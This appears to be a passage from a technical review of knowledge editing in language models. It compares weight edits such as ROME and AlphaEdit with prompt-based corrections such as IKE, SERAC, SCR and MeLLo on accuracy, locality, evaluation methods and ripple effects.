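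Zheng and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time. The table shows the share of cases in which GPT-J gave the right object a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Prompt for GPT-J | New fact, original wording | New fact, paraphrased | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| Bare fact | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE, 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
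| IKE without copy | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| IKE without update | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without retain | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE, random selection | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| IKE, random order | 100 | 95.4 | 75.1 |
| IKE, 4 demonstrations | 99.6 | 83.5 | 67.5 |

The score on the original wording is nearly the same in every row with a correction, so GPT-J can copy the new object without examples. The demonstrations mainly affect how widely it applies the fact. Without retain demonstrations, the neighborhood score drops from 77.0 to 11.5, far below the 37.9 with the bare fact alone. Copy and update demonstrations always end in the new object, so a prompt with no other kind creates a pattern of repeating it whatever the question is.

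Removing the update demonstrations has the opposite effect. The neighborhood score returns to the level of the uncorrected model, but the paraphrase score falls from 95.2 to 73.8, well below the score with the bare fact. GPT-J then tends to answer a reworded question about the fact as if it were about something else. The paraphrase score is also lower with four demonstrations than with none.

Random selection lowers the neighborhood score to 45.0 and leaves the paraphrase score almost unchanged. A retain demonstration about an unrelated topic probably does little to help the model distinguish the question about Messi from the one about Marquinhos, because the two are so similar.

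The neighborhood scores may overstate the benefit of the retain demonstrations, because both the demonstrations and the test questions keep the relation and change the subject. Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that keeps the subject and changes the relation. The score is the probability of the new object under the edited relation divided by its average probability under other relations, so a higher score means that the correction affected other relations less. For Messi, the test would compare the probability of Inter Miami after "plays for" with its probability after phrases about other things, such as his birthplace or language. The bare fact scored 2.3 and IKE scored 2.1, so the demonstrations didn't help with a kind of question they did not illustrate.

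IKE also depends less on simple wording than its template suggests. In 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-sentence fact with a longer passage adapted from Wikipedia. IKE then scored 75 on the edited facts and 73 on neighboring subjects, compared with 65 and 64 for the passage alone.

Later work has kept IKE's design and focused on its weak point, locality. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) ran IKE on Llama-2-7B with zsRE and measured 99.6% reliability and 99.2% generalization but only 64.1% locality. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a retriever to choose the retain demonstrations. In one of its two case studies, the correction was about a place but some of IKE's retain demonstrations were about languages, and the model answered wrongly. It answered correctly when all the retain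 demonstrations were about places. Two chosen cases don't show how common the problem is. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its prompts from copy, update and retain demonstrations.

### Larger models make better use of the demonstrations

Zheng and colleagues ran IKE on five models, all released between 2019 and 2022.

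| Model | Parameters | Paraphrased | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 96.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 97.5 | 79.8 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 98.8 | 85.1 |

Both scores rise from the smallest model to the largest, though not at every step. GPT-2 XL's input has room for only 16 demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-J scored 91.7 on paraphrases and 73.6 on neighboring subjects, so part of the gap between these two models comes from the number of demonstrations. The models also had different training data, so it is hard to attribute the higher scores to size alone.

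The contrast with the bare fact is more informative. Going from GPT-J to OPT-175B, the neighborhood score fell from 37.9 to 32.3 with the bare fact but rose from 77.0 to 85.1 with IKE. That is within two points of OPT's score without any correction. The larger model copied at least as indiscriminately when it had no examples, but it followed the examples better when it had them. (How IKE compares with ROME on the same test is a matter for the next section.)

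### A store of corrections and a scope decision

IKE puts the new fact in the input for every question, and the model has to determine whether it applies. A system with thousands of corrections cannot put them all in every prompt. It needs a store, a way to find the relevant correction, and a scope decision about whether that correction belongs in the prompt. If the system rules a question out of scope, the original model receives the question alone and gives the same answer as before, so locality for that question is perfect.

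SERAC, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, makes the scope decision with a trained classifier. The classifier $g(c,q)$ estimates the probability that the question $q$ falls within the scope of the stored correction $c$. If $c^*$ is the correction with the highest estimate, the answer is

$$f^*(q)=\begin{cases} h(c^*,q) & \text{if } g(c^*,q)\ge 0.5\\ f(q) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

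Here $f$ is the original model and $h$ is a second, smaller model, which receives the correction and the question joined together. For a question about Messi's club, its input would be

```
Who does Lionel Messi play for? Inter Miami. Which club is Messi at?
```

Mitchell and colleagues call $h$ the counterfactual model because it answers as if the correction were true. The original model never receives the correction. SERAC is therefore a hybrid, because the correction is supplied as text, but to a separate model trained to use it.

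In its cheaper version, the classifier computes an embedding for the correction and another for the question, and treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability. The threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to a squared distance of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training uses pairs of a correction with a question inside its scope, $q_{\text{in}}$, and one outside it, $q_{\text{out}}$, and minimizes the average of

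$$-\log g(c,q_{\text{in}}) - \log\big(1-g(c,q_{\text{out}})\big)$$

The difficult pairs are those where the question's wording is misleading about whether the correction applies. "True or false: Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" names the old club, but the correction changes its answer. "Which club does Marquinhos play for?" looks very similar to the corrected question, but its answer should stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues built test sets with both kinds of question.

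The counterfactual model is trained separately to take a correction and an in-scope question and give the right answer. Neither part of SERAC uses the original model's weights, so one trained SERAC can serve several models. The drawback is that the small counterfactual model answers every in-scope question, no matter how capable the original model is.

Newer models follow instructions well enough to do without both trained parts. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, proposed SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which stores corrections as plain sentences and uses the original model to judge scope and to answer. An off-the-shelf retriever first picks the few stored sentences most similar to the question. The model then receives them with an instruction to return the one that matches what the question asks, or to reply that no fact is relevant:

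```
Facts: Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. [other retrieved facts]
Question: In which league does Messi play?
```

If the model selects a fact, a second prompt tells it to answer from that fact, reasoning from it where necessary:

```
Updated Fact: Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami.
Question: In which league does Messi play?
```

If it selects nothing, it answers the question without any added fact.

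He and colleagues added the confirmation step because similarity alone does not reliably show whether a correction applies to a question. "When was Lionel Messi born?" closely resembles the stored sentence because both are about Messi, but the correction is irrelevant to it. In their plot of the similarity between test questions and the store, questions about another attribute of the same subject scored so high that no cut-off would have separated them from the questions whose answers the correction should change.

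Retrieving more candidates makes it more likely that the needed correction is among them, but it also gives the model more opportunities to choose a wrong one. With Llama-2 on a set of counterfactual Wikidata edits, five candidates gave the best average score but noticeably lower locality, while on zsRE a single candidate worked best. He and colleagues recommend three to five.

The model itself confirms and applies the correction, so SCR can improve when the model does. With the same retriever, reliability on the Wikidata edits was 52.3% for Llama-2-7B and 92.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On zsRE it was 79.8% and 78.9%, so a newer model does not guarantee an improvement.

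Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, went back to a trained filter in their system, KEDAS. It stores each correction as a question with its answer, as a statement, and as a statement with an alias, so that it can also retrieve a correction about Lionel Messi when a question calls him "Leo Messi". A classifier then discards retrieved corrections that do not fit the question. If any remain, they go to a version of the model with LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices trained to make the model better at using corrections. If none remain, the original model answers. Tang and colleagues trained the adapters once, before anyone entered a correction, and adding a correction does not change them.

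### Splitting the question

One retrieval is not always enough. Suppose the store also contained a correction about Inter Miami's league. The question "In which league does Messi play?" does not mention Inter Miami, so a search with that question could easily miss this correction. The system can search for the club by name only after it has applied the correction about Messi.

MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed alongside their multi-hop test set, answers a multi-hop question one link at a time. The prompt begins with four worked examples of the procedure. The model writes a sub-question and drafts an answer from the facts in its weights. A retriever fetches the stored correction closest to the sub-question, and the system adds it to the prompt. The model checks whether the correction contradicts its draft and replaces the draft if it does. It then uses the resulting answer to write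 the next sub-question, or gives the final answer.

With the Messi correction in the store, the loop would run like this:

| Sub-question | Draft answer | Closest correction | Contradiction? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which club does Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami | yes | Inter Miami |
| In which league does Inter Miami play? | Major League Soccer | Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami | no | Major League Soccer |

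The retriever returns its best match even when nothing in the store is relevant, as in the second row. MeLLo has no similarity threshold to reject such a match, so the check for contradiction determines whether a correction is in scope. An irrelevant correction normally does no harm because it doesn't contradict the draft.

MeLLo, the method of Zhong and colleagues, needs no training and no access to the model's weights, so it also works with models that are available only through a company's interface. But the model must be able to split a question sensibly, keep to the format and recognize a contradiction. MeLLo's performance therefore depends heavily on the model. On the complex questions in *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025), it scored 39.47 with GPT-4o-mini but only 3.83 with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

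### Two answers inside one model

A correction in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can still recall Paris Saint-Germain. At the end of "Lionel Messi plays for", both the recalled club and the club in the prompt can influence the next token.

Attention can bring in the new club. Each attention head assigns a weight $\alpha_j$ to every token $j$ up to the current one. The weights add up to 1. The head then adds to the current token's hidden state

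$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, W h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $W$ is a matrix fixed in training. If a head puts most of its weight on "Inter" in the correction, and its matrix preserves the identity of that token, the sum makes "Inter" more probable as the next token. This amounts to copying a word from the input.

To see how copying and recall combine, let $u_t$ be the vector that the model uses to score token $t$, and let $d = u_{\text{Inter}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$. Since every block adds its output to the hidden state, the lead of "Inter" over "Paris" is also a sum, leaving aside a normalization step:

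$$d\cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_l d\cdot a^{(l)} + \sum_l d\cdot m^{(l)}$$

Blocks that copy from the correction contribute positive terms, and blocks that carry the recalled club contribute negative ones. If copying contributes 3 and recall contributes −2, the lead is 1, which makes "Inter" $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable as "Paris". If recall contributes −4 instead, the lead is −1 and "Paris" is more probable, even though the correction is still in the input.

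Zheng and colleagues' measurements in GPT-J are consistent with this. They called an old object forgotten if a correction removed more than half of its original probability. By this standard, the bare fact caused forgetting in 64.1% of cases, IKE in 50.5%, and ROME in 99.3%. The old objects had low probabilities to begin with, however, since even ROME reduced them by only 7.7 percentage points on average.

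Copying may also explain the bare fact's poor neighborhood score. "Marquinhos plays for" repeats two words of the correction, so an attention head that copies what followed "plays for" earlier in the input would copy "Inter Miami" here too. A scope decision prevents this by keeping the correction out of the input. MeLLo instead has the model write down its recalled answer before it receives the correction, so both are in the text and the model can compare them explicitly for a conflict.

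In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. They followed the two candidate answers through the network with logit inspection, which converts internal states into scores for possible next tokens. The mechanism that recalls the fact and the one that follows the prompt both left traces in many components. Changing the attention weights at certain positions was enough to strengthen or weaken one mechanism's effect on the answer.

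*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. It confirmed that attention blocks contribute more to the outcome than MLP blocks and that particular heads specialize in handling the competing information. This is compatible with the idea that MLP blocks store the old fact. If, as Meng and colleagues proposed, attention carries the recalled object from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, both clubs could arrive there through attention.

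Dotsinski and colleagues found far less specialization among heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, than in GPT-2, where particular heads promote either the text in the prompt or the stored fact. In Llama, this competition may be spread over many heads, which would make it harder to predict from a few of them whether the model will follow a correction in the prompt.

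## Which repair is more accurate and more local for a single fact?

On CounterFact, the test that many early studies used, the best weight edit and the best prompt correction score almost the same. When models have to write out their answers, the prompt correction usually gets more of them right, with at least one clear exception. Which repair does less damage elsewhere depends on whether the test covers other subjects or other facts about the same subject.

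### ROME and IKE on CounterFact

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared IKE, their prompt with 32 demonstrations, with ROME on GPT-J, using 2,000 CounterFact records. They ran ROME with Meng and colleagues' published code. They also tested ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning step into a more targeted change. Neither of these two weight edits depends on causal tracing.

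| Repair of GPT-J | Original wording | Paraphrased | Neighboring subjects | Combined score | Margin on neighbors | Over-editing, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 | 7.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 | −48.6 | 19.5 |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 | −3.3 | – |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 | 24.1 |
| Bare fact in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 | −2.8 | 1.0 |
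| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 1.7 |

The first three columns give the percentage of cases in which the model rated the right object more probable than the wrong one. The combined score is their harmonic mean. For the bare fact, it is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{99.7}+\frac{1}{91.0}+\frac{1}{37.9}} = \frac{3}{0.01003+0.01099+0.02639} \approx 63.3$$

The ordinary average of the same three numbers is 76.2. The harmonic mean is lower because the smallest number contributes the largest term to the denominator. Perfect reliability therefore can't make up for poor locality, which is why fine-tuning scores only 28.7.

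ROME's combined score is 1.9 points higher than IKE's. About two thirds of that gap comes from paraphrases, where ROME leads by 4.4 points, compared with 1.5 on neighboring subjects. Prompting with the bare fact scores far below both, but about the same as MEND, even though MEND requires training a second network and the prompt only adds a sentence to the input.

IKE had two advantages over ROME in this comparison. It chose its demonstrations from the 19,919 CounterFact records outside the test, which have the same format as the test questions, and it received the right correction with every question. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) object that supplying the correction is idealized, because in practice a system first has to find the one a question needs. ROME doesn't need this step because its edited weights apply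 to every question.

### A 30-point gain in specificity

ROME kept slightly more of the neighboring answers than IKE, 78.5% to 77.0%. But IKE had a larger margin on neighboring subjects, 35.2 percentage points to ROME's 5.0. The margin is the average probability of the right object minus the average probability of the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues base their claim that IKE gains 30 points over ROME in specificity, their word for locality, on this measure.

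Suppose that after a correction about Messi, the model completes "Marquinhos plays for" with Paris Saint-Germain at 40% and Inter Miami at 5%, a margin of 35 percentage points. If the probabilities were 6% and 1%, the margin would be 5 points. The right club has the higher probability in both cases, so each counts as one neighboring fact preserved.

Locality means that answers stay as they were, so a larger margin is a poor measure of it, though it may well be useful because it makes the right answer more likely to appear when the model writes freely. Without any correction, GPT-J's margin on these questions was 7.4. ROME lowered it by 2.4 points, while IKE raised it by 27.8. Judged by how far the margin moved, ROME changed the model's behavior on neighboring subjects much less.

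The increase probably comes from the demonstrations. When Zheng and colleagues removed the retain demonstrations, which show the model when to keep its old answer, the margin fell from 35.2 to −47.6. Some of these demonstrations may contain the answer to the test question, because IKE's search for similar records considers the old object, and CounterFact's neighbors share that object. For the Messi correction, a similar record might be about another Paris player, and its retain demonstration could end in "Paris Saint-Germain", so the model could copy the right club for Marquinhos from the prompt. This would also help explain why choosing the demonstrations at random lowered the share of neighbors kept to 45.0%.

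### Other facts about the same subject

The last column of the table comes from the test that keeps the edited subject and changes the relation. The score is the new object's probability under the edited relation divided by its average probability under the other relations. At a ratio near 1, the model would be about as likely to complete a phrase about Messi's birthplace with "Inter Miami" as to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" that way. Zheng and colleagues counted a record as over-edited if the ratio was below 1.1. By this count, ROME over-edited in 24.1% of records, IKE in 1.7% and the bare fact in 1.0%.

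The size of the difference depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, the rates were 0.4% for ROME and 0.1% for IKE, so nearly all of ROME's failures had a ratio between 1.0 and 1.1. The average ratios were closer together, at 1.7 for ROME and 2.1 for IKE, but IKE still did better.

That order fits how the repairs work. Questions that begin with Messi's name all use the key that ROME edits. With a bare fact in the prompt, the model copies the answer mainly when a question repeats the fact's relation, as "Marquinhos plays for" does and "Lionel Messi was born in" does not. So the bare fact has the lowest over-editing rate in the table but the second-lowest score on neighboring subjects.

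CounterFact's combined score measures locality only on neighboring subjects. If it also included other facts about the edited subject, IKE would have scored better relative to ROME, and possibly higher.

### What the older scores counted

All the scores so far come from comparing probabilities, so GPT-J never had to write an answer. Suppose it gives Inter Miami 4%, Paris Saint-Germain 3% and Barcelona 20%. The repair counts as a success because Inter Miami is more probable than Paris Saint-Germain, but if GPT-J writes its most probable answer, it will name Barcelona.

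Teacher forcing can also give credit for an answer that the model would not write. If the target answer is "Inter Miami", a model that would begin with "Paris" still earns half a point if it predicts "Miami" after the scorer supplies "Inter".

Pohl and colleagues applied each scoring method to GPT-J without any correction, to show how high a model can score without one. On zsRE, it scored 27.8% when the scorer supplied the earlier tokens and 6.6% when the model wrote 20 tokens on its own. On CounterFact, it scored 61.4% when choosing between two answers and 20.0% when it wrote its own answer.

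On both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, MEMIT beat the plain prompt correction at ranking two answers but did worse at generating an answer. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 77.9% on ranking, compared with 74.5% for the prompt correction, and 31.3% on generation, compared with 40.4%. The prompt correction also scored higher under teacher forcing on both models. Pohl and colleagues applied 16 corrections at a time, so these are not quite single-fact results, but MEMIT is designed for larger batches than that.

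When a model writes freely, scoring its answer by searching for the expected words can count a wrong answer as correct. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It began with the Italian Parliament and later wrote that he was born in Rome. The expected answer was "Rome", so the search counted the text as correct. Such accidental matches are more likely in longer outputs.

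Most editing methods came out before researchers began to insist on tests with freely generated answers. A review by He and colleagues examined how the original papers on 12 methods had tested them. Only the paper by Cohen and colleagues, with the "Imagine that" prompt, had the model generate its answers freely. The papers on ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did not, and neither did the paper on IKE. The near-perfect scores of both kinds of repair therefore need retesting.

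### One correction at a time, with written answers

Ren and colleagues ran such a test in their 2026 paper. Ordinary models could write up to 50 tokens, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, could write up to 1,024. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then judged whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. Its judgements matched human judgements on 96% of 250 randomly chosen answers. The 4% disagreement is small compared with most of the differences below.

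The prompt correction was SCR, in which the model itself confirms that a retrieved correction fits the question. The table gives results on zsRE for one correction at a time, in percent.

| Model | Repair | Reliability | Generalization | Score on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| | ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 |
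| | SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| | ROME | 57.4 | 51.9 | 5.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 37.7 | 29.8 | 7.1 |
| | SCR | 70.4 | 70.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 2.2 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| | ROME | 68.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| | SCR | 49.3 | 58.4 | 11.6 |

SCR's lead is largest on the DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, where it corrected about twice as many facts as AlphaEdit. SCR also led on a set of counterfactual Wikidata edits, with a reliability of 72%, compared with 31% for AlphaEdit and 30% for ROME. The weight edits were also much less reliable when the question was reworded. AlphaEdit's score on this set fell from 31% to 5%, while SCR's fell only from 72% to 67%.

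Qwen3-14B is the exception on the test a person is most likely to try first, whether the model now gives the corrected fact. ROME corrected 68.5% of the facts on this model and SCR only 49.3%. SCR still did better on paraphrases and on average over all the measures. The cause of SCR's low score is unclear. The model can evidently use a corrected sentence, since it reached 85.4% with SCR when the store held the whole set of corrections. It may reject the sentence more often when there is only one to choose from.

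The weight edits also did far better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model the same size as the DeepSeek one. Reliability for a single edit was 80% for ROME, 79% for MEMIT and 83% for AlphaEdit, so strict scoring of written answers doesn't by itself explain the 36% and 43% on the reasoning model. Generalization was lower, at 71%, 48% and 51% respectively.

AlphaEdit's results also depend on its settings. In a separate test with its original code, Ren and colleagues changed only the strength of the penalty on large updates. Making the penalty ten times as strong lowered reliability from 86.6% to 65.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raised it from 23.8% to 47.5% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A weight edit that scores badly on a new model may only need different settings, but finding them takes time, and a correction in the prompt doesn't need this tuning.

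Three of the five people behind this comparison had also designed SCR, and Zheng and colleagues had likewise designed IKE, the method they tested. This is no reason to dismiss either result, and Ren and colleagues present SCR as a reference baseline, not as a competitor. But it makes the agreement with Pohl and colleagues more valuable, because they were studying how to evaluate editors and were not testing a method of their own.

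### Locality scores that measure accuracy

The last column of the table above shows what Ren and colleagues call locality. An unedited model should score 100 on it, but theirs scores 15.5 or less because, according to the appendix, the judge compared answers with the true answers instead of the unedited model's answers. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in other locality scores.

The column therefore shows how many unrelated questions the model answers correctly. On Llama-2-13B, the score rose from 12.6 to 18.5 with SCR, which could not happen if it measured whether answers stayed the same. A drop in the score still indicates damage. On the DeepSeek model, ROME lowered the share of correct answers from 15.5% to 3.0%, a loss of about four fifths. AlphaEdit lost 2 points, and SCR lost none. The scores can't show whether wrong answers changed into other wrong answers, and most of the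 answers were wrong from the start.

A further check in the appendix does compare the model with its former self.

| Repair | Matching tokens (%) | Identical answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 38.4 | 20.7 |
| SCR | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 |

After a single ROME edit, fewer than 3 in 100 unrelated answers kept their exact wording. Exact wording is a strict standard, because changing one word early in an answer usually changes the words after it, and two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Even so, the result suggests that the edit is less local than it appears on CounterFact, where ROME lowered GPT-J's score on neighboring subjects by less than 5 points. CounterFact tests a choice between two given objects, which can stay the same even when the text the model would write has changed.

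SCR did much better than the weight edits, but about a third of its unrelated answers changed too. Its two scores are almost equal, so an answer either stayed exactly the same or changed almost completely. A scope decision would produce this pattern, because it either leaves the input unchanged or adds a correction by mistake. A benchmark with few questions that no correction applies to would reveal few of these mistakes.

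GRACE, the last method in the table, shows that perfect locality is worth little by itself. It doesn't change the original weights, but stores replacement hidden states and uses them only when an input is very close to a stored one. On the DeepSeek model, it corrected 31% of the facts in their original wording but only 3% of the paraphrased ones, the same as with no repair. It never changed an unrelated answer because it hardly ever acted on anything but the exact question.

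### Edits that the model reasons away

Ren and colleagues examined individual failures on the reasoning model. In one, the edit was supposed to make Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model began with the name Dagobert, but then wrote that Eteocles had been a king of the Franks, that his father was probably Clovis I, and that Dagobert was a later king. Its final answer was Clovis I.

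This is neither the new answer nor the true one, Oedipus. The edit seems to have made the model associate Eteocles with the Frankish kingdom instead of Greek myth, without giving it a definite answer about who his father was. This resembles the essence drift that Meng and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL.

How locate-then-edit methods find the new value helps explain such failures. The optimizer makes the new object probable directly after the edited prompt, but does nothing to keep the model's output consistent with it several hundred words later. A reasoning model therefore has many more opportunities to contradict the edit than an ordinary model that has to answer in a few words. When the correction is in the prompt, it stays in the input throughout the reasoning, and attention can return to it at every step. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap between 43% and 85%, although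 Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

Under the old teacher-forced scoring, the edit would have looked like a success because "Dagobert" was the first thing the model wrote.

### Corrections of real mistakes

The failed Dagobert edit would have made the model believe something false. Another failed edit was meant to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax, but the model ended up with the correct answer, Hercules. Tests that use false corrections count this return to the right answer as unreliability. When someone wants to fix a real mistake, the same tendency could be harmful if the model returns to an outdated fact, as when it reasons its way from Inter Miami back to Paris Saint-Germain. It could be harmless if the model never had a firm answer to return to.

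In Yang and colleagues' strict tests on real mistakes, six editing methods had an average reliability of 38.9%. An average over methods is a poor estimate for the best one. In Ren and colleagues' single-edit results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reliability ranged from 83% for AlphaEdit to 3% for WISE, which puts corrections in added parameters. The average also doesn't show how well a sentence in the prompt would have done on the same mistakes. A fair comparison would give both repairs the same list of a model's own errors, with true corrections, and judge the written answers. Huang and colleagues built such lists, but the head-to-head results above for ROME, IKE and SCR come from tests made for counterfactual edits.

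Ren and colleagues have some evidence that weight edits don't work better on facts the model is less sure of, as the facts it gets wrong often are. They divided zsRE corrections into two groups by the model's confidence and edited one fact at a time. AlphaEdit succeeded on 86% of the facts in the high-confidence group and 75% in the low-confidence group. The figures were 85% and 66% for MEMIT, and 83% and 78% for ROME. On paraphrased questions, however, ROME did better in the low-confidence group, 73% to 65%.

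Real corrections, unlike invented ones, can replace an answer that is still true of an earlier date. Messi played for Paris in 2022 even though he later moved to Miami, so a corrected model should give his new team but keep the old fact with its date. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 2,067 dated facts about sports teams, employers and offices, such as Tom Brady playing for the New England Patriots in 2019 and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020. They gave the model the facts about each subject in chronological order, then measured the oldest fact's final probability as a share of its probability just after it was added. IKE kept 88% and ROME kept 0.08%.

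The contrast is extreme partly because the two methods store facts differently. IKE had every dated fact in its input, so the model only had to read the right one. ROME stored each new team under nearly the same key as the previous team, overwriting it. Someone who corrects Messi's club with a weight edit should therefore also check what the model now answers about 2022.

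## Which repair carries over to the facts that follow?

In most published tests, a correction in the prompt changes more of the dependent facts than a weight edit does. The size of this advantage is hard to measure, partly because the best-known comparison leaves out corrections that failed. Weight edits do worst on questions that lead to the corrected subject without naming it. Two research groups attribute this to later layers that the usual edit doesn't change, and their repairs edit those layers too.

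### Six tests for one edit

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a test set that pairs each edit with questions about its ripple effects. The questions are within two links of the edit's subject or object and fall under six criteria. In their example, the edit gives the musician Prince another sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
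| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation works both ways |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
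| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

The two kinds of compositionality differ in whether the edited fact comes first or second in the chain. For Messi's transfer, a compositionality I question would be which league he plays in. The question names Messi, so the edited fact comes first. A compositionality II question would be which club the captain of Argentina's national team plays for, and the model has to work out that the captain is Messi before it can use the edited fact.

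The edits come in three groups. RECENT has 2,000 real facts that editors added to Wikidata after July 2022. RANDOM and POPULAR each have 1,000 counterfactual edits. The subjects in RANDOM span every level of popularity, while those in POPULAR have heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Cohen and colleagues wrote the logical rules by hand. Under one rule, if a person's mother changes, the new mother's other children become that person's siblings.

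### "Imagine that" against ROME

The prompt correction was a single sentence beginning "Imagine that". The table gives the results on RANDOM, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has results only for the prompt correction because its weights are not public.

| Criterion | LLaMA, ROME | LLaMA, prompt | GPT-NeoX, ROME | GPT-NeoX, prompt | GPT-3, prompt |
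|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 54.3 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 69.0 |
| Compositionality I | 35.5 | 73.8 | 49.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Compositionality II | 49.5 | 80.3 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 89.7 |
| Subject aliasing | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 17.8 | 100 | 30.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 100 |
| Average | 48.7 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 81.0 | 90.3 |

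Part of the prompt's lead comes from preservation, which counts for a sixth of the average even though RANDOM has only 0.4 such questions per edit. Preservation and relation specificity also test whether the repair left other facts unchanged, and aliasing is close to paraphrasing. On the logical and compositional criteria alone, the prompt averages 75.1 on LLaMA and 74.7 on GPT-NeoX, while ROME averages 46.4 and 56.0. The prompt's lead is then about five points smaller on LLaMA and four points smaller on GPT-NeoX, but still large.

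With GPT-NeoX, ROME averaged slightly higher than the prompt on RECENT, 71.4 to 69.9, because the prompt scored only 29.0 on compositionality I. With LLaMA, the prompt led by at least 22 points in all three groups.

Prompting often scored lowest on logical generalization. LLaMA scored 59.6 for RECENT edits and 57.2 for POPULAR ones, and GPT-3 scored only 33.3 and 31.0. A sentence that names Prince's new mother doesn't mention her other children, so the model has to recall them and infer that they are now Prince's siblings. ROME did no better. On GPT-J, it scored 53.8 on logical generalization for RANDOM edits but 5.5 for POPULAR ones, whose subjects have many more facts attached to them.

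GPT-3 scored low because it often declined to answer. Cohen and colleagues read 100 of its answers to logical questions and found that 49 gave no answer, only text such as "unknown" or "a mystery". LLaMA declined in 28 of 100. The wording "Imagine that" may have contributed by presenting the new fact as a hypothesis, whose consequences could reasonably be called unknown.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures of each repair on LLaMA, across all criteria.

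| Repair of LLaMA | Old answer | No answer | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| Prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

These are shares of the failures, and ROME failed much more often, on about 47% of the questions averaged over the three groups, compared with about 18% for the prompt. Combining the two sets of figures suggests that, out of 100 questions, ROME would leave roughly 21 unanswered and give 16 wrong or unrelated answers, while the prompt would leave roughly 13 unanswered and give 3 wrong or unrelated answers. So although most of the prompt's failures were abstentions, it probably abstained less often than ROME overall.

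### What the filter does to the comparison

All these scores exclude both the edits that failed on the direct question and the questions that the model could not answer beforehand. For LLaMA on RANDOM, about 80% of the weight edits and 49% of the questions remained after this filtering.

The filter is useful because it removes cases where the correction itself failed or the model lacked the knowledge it needed. The score therefore measures how often a successful correction carries over to facts the model can work out.

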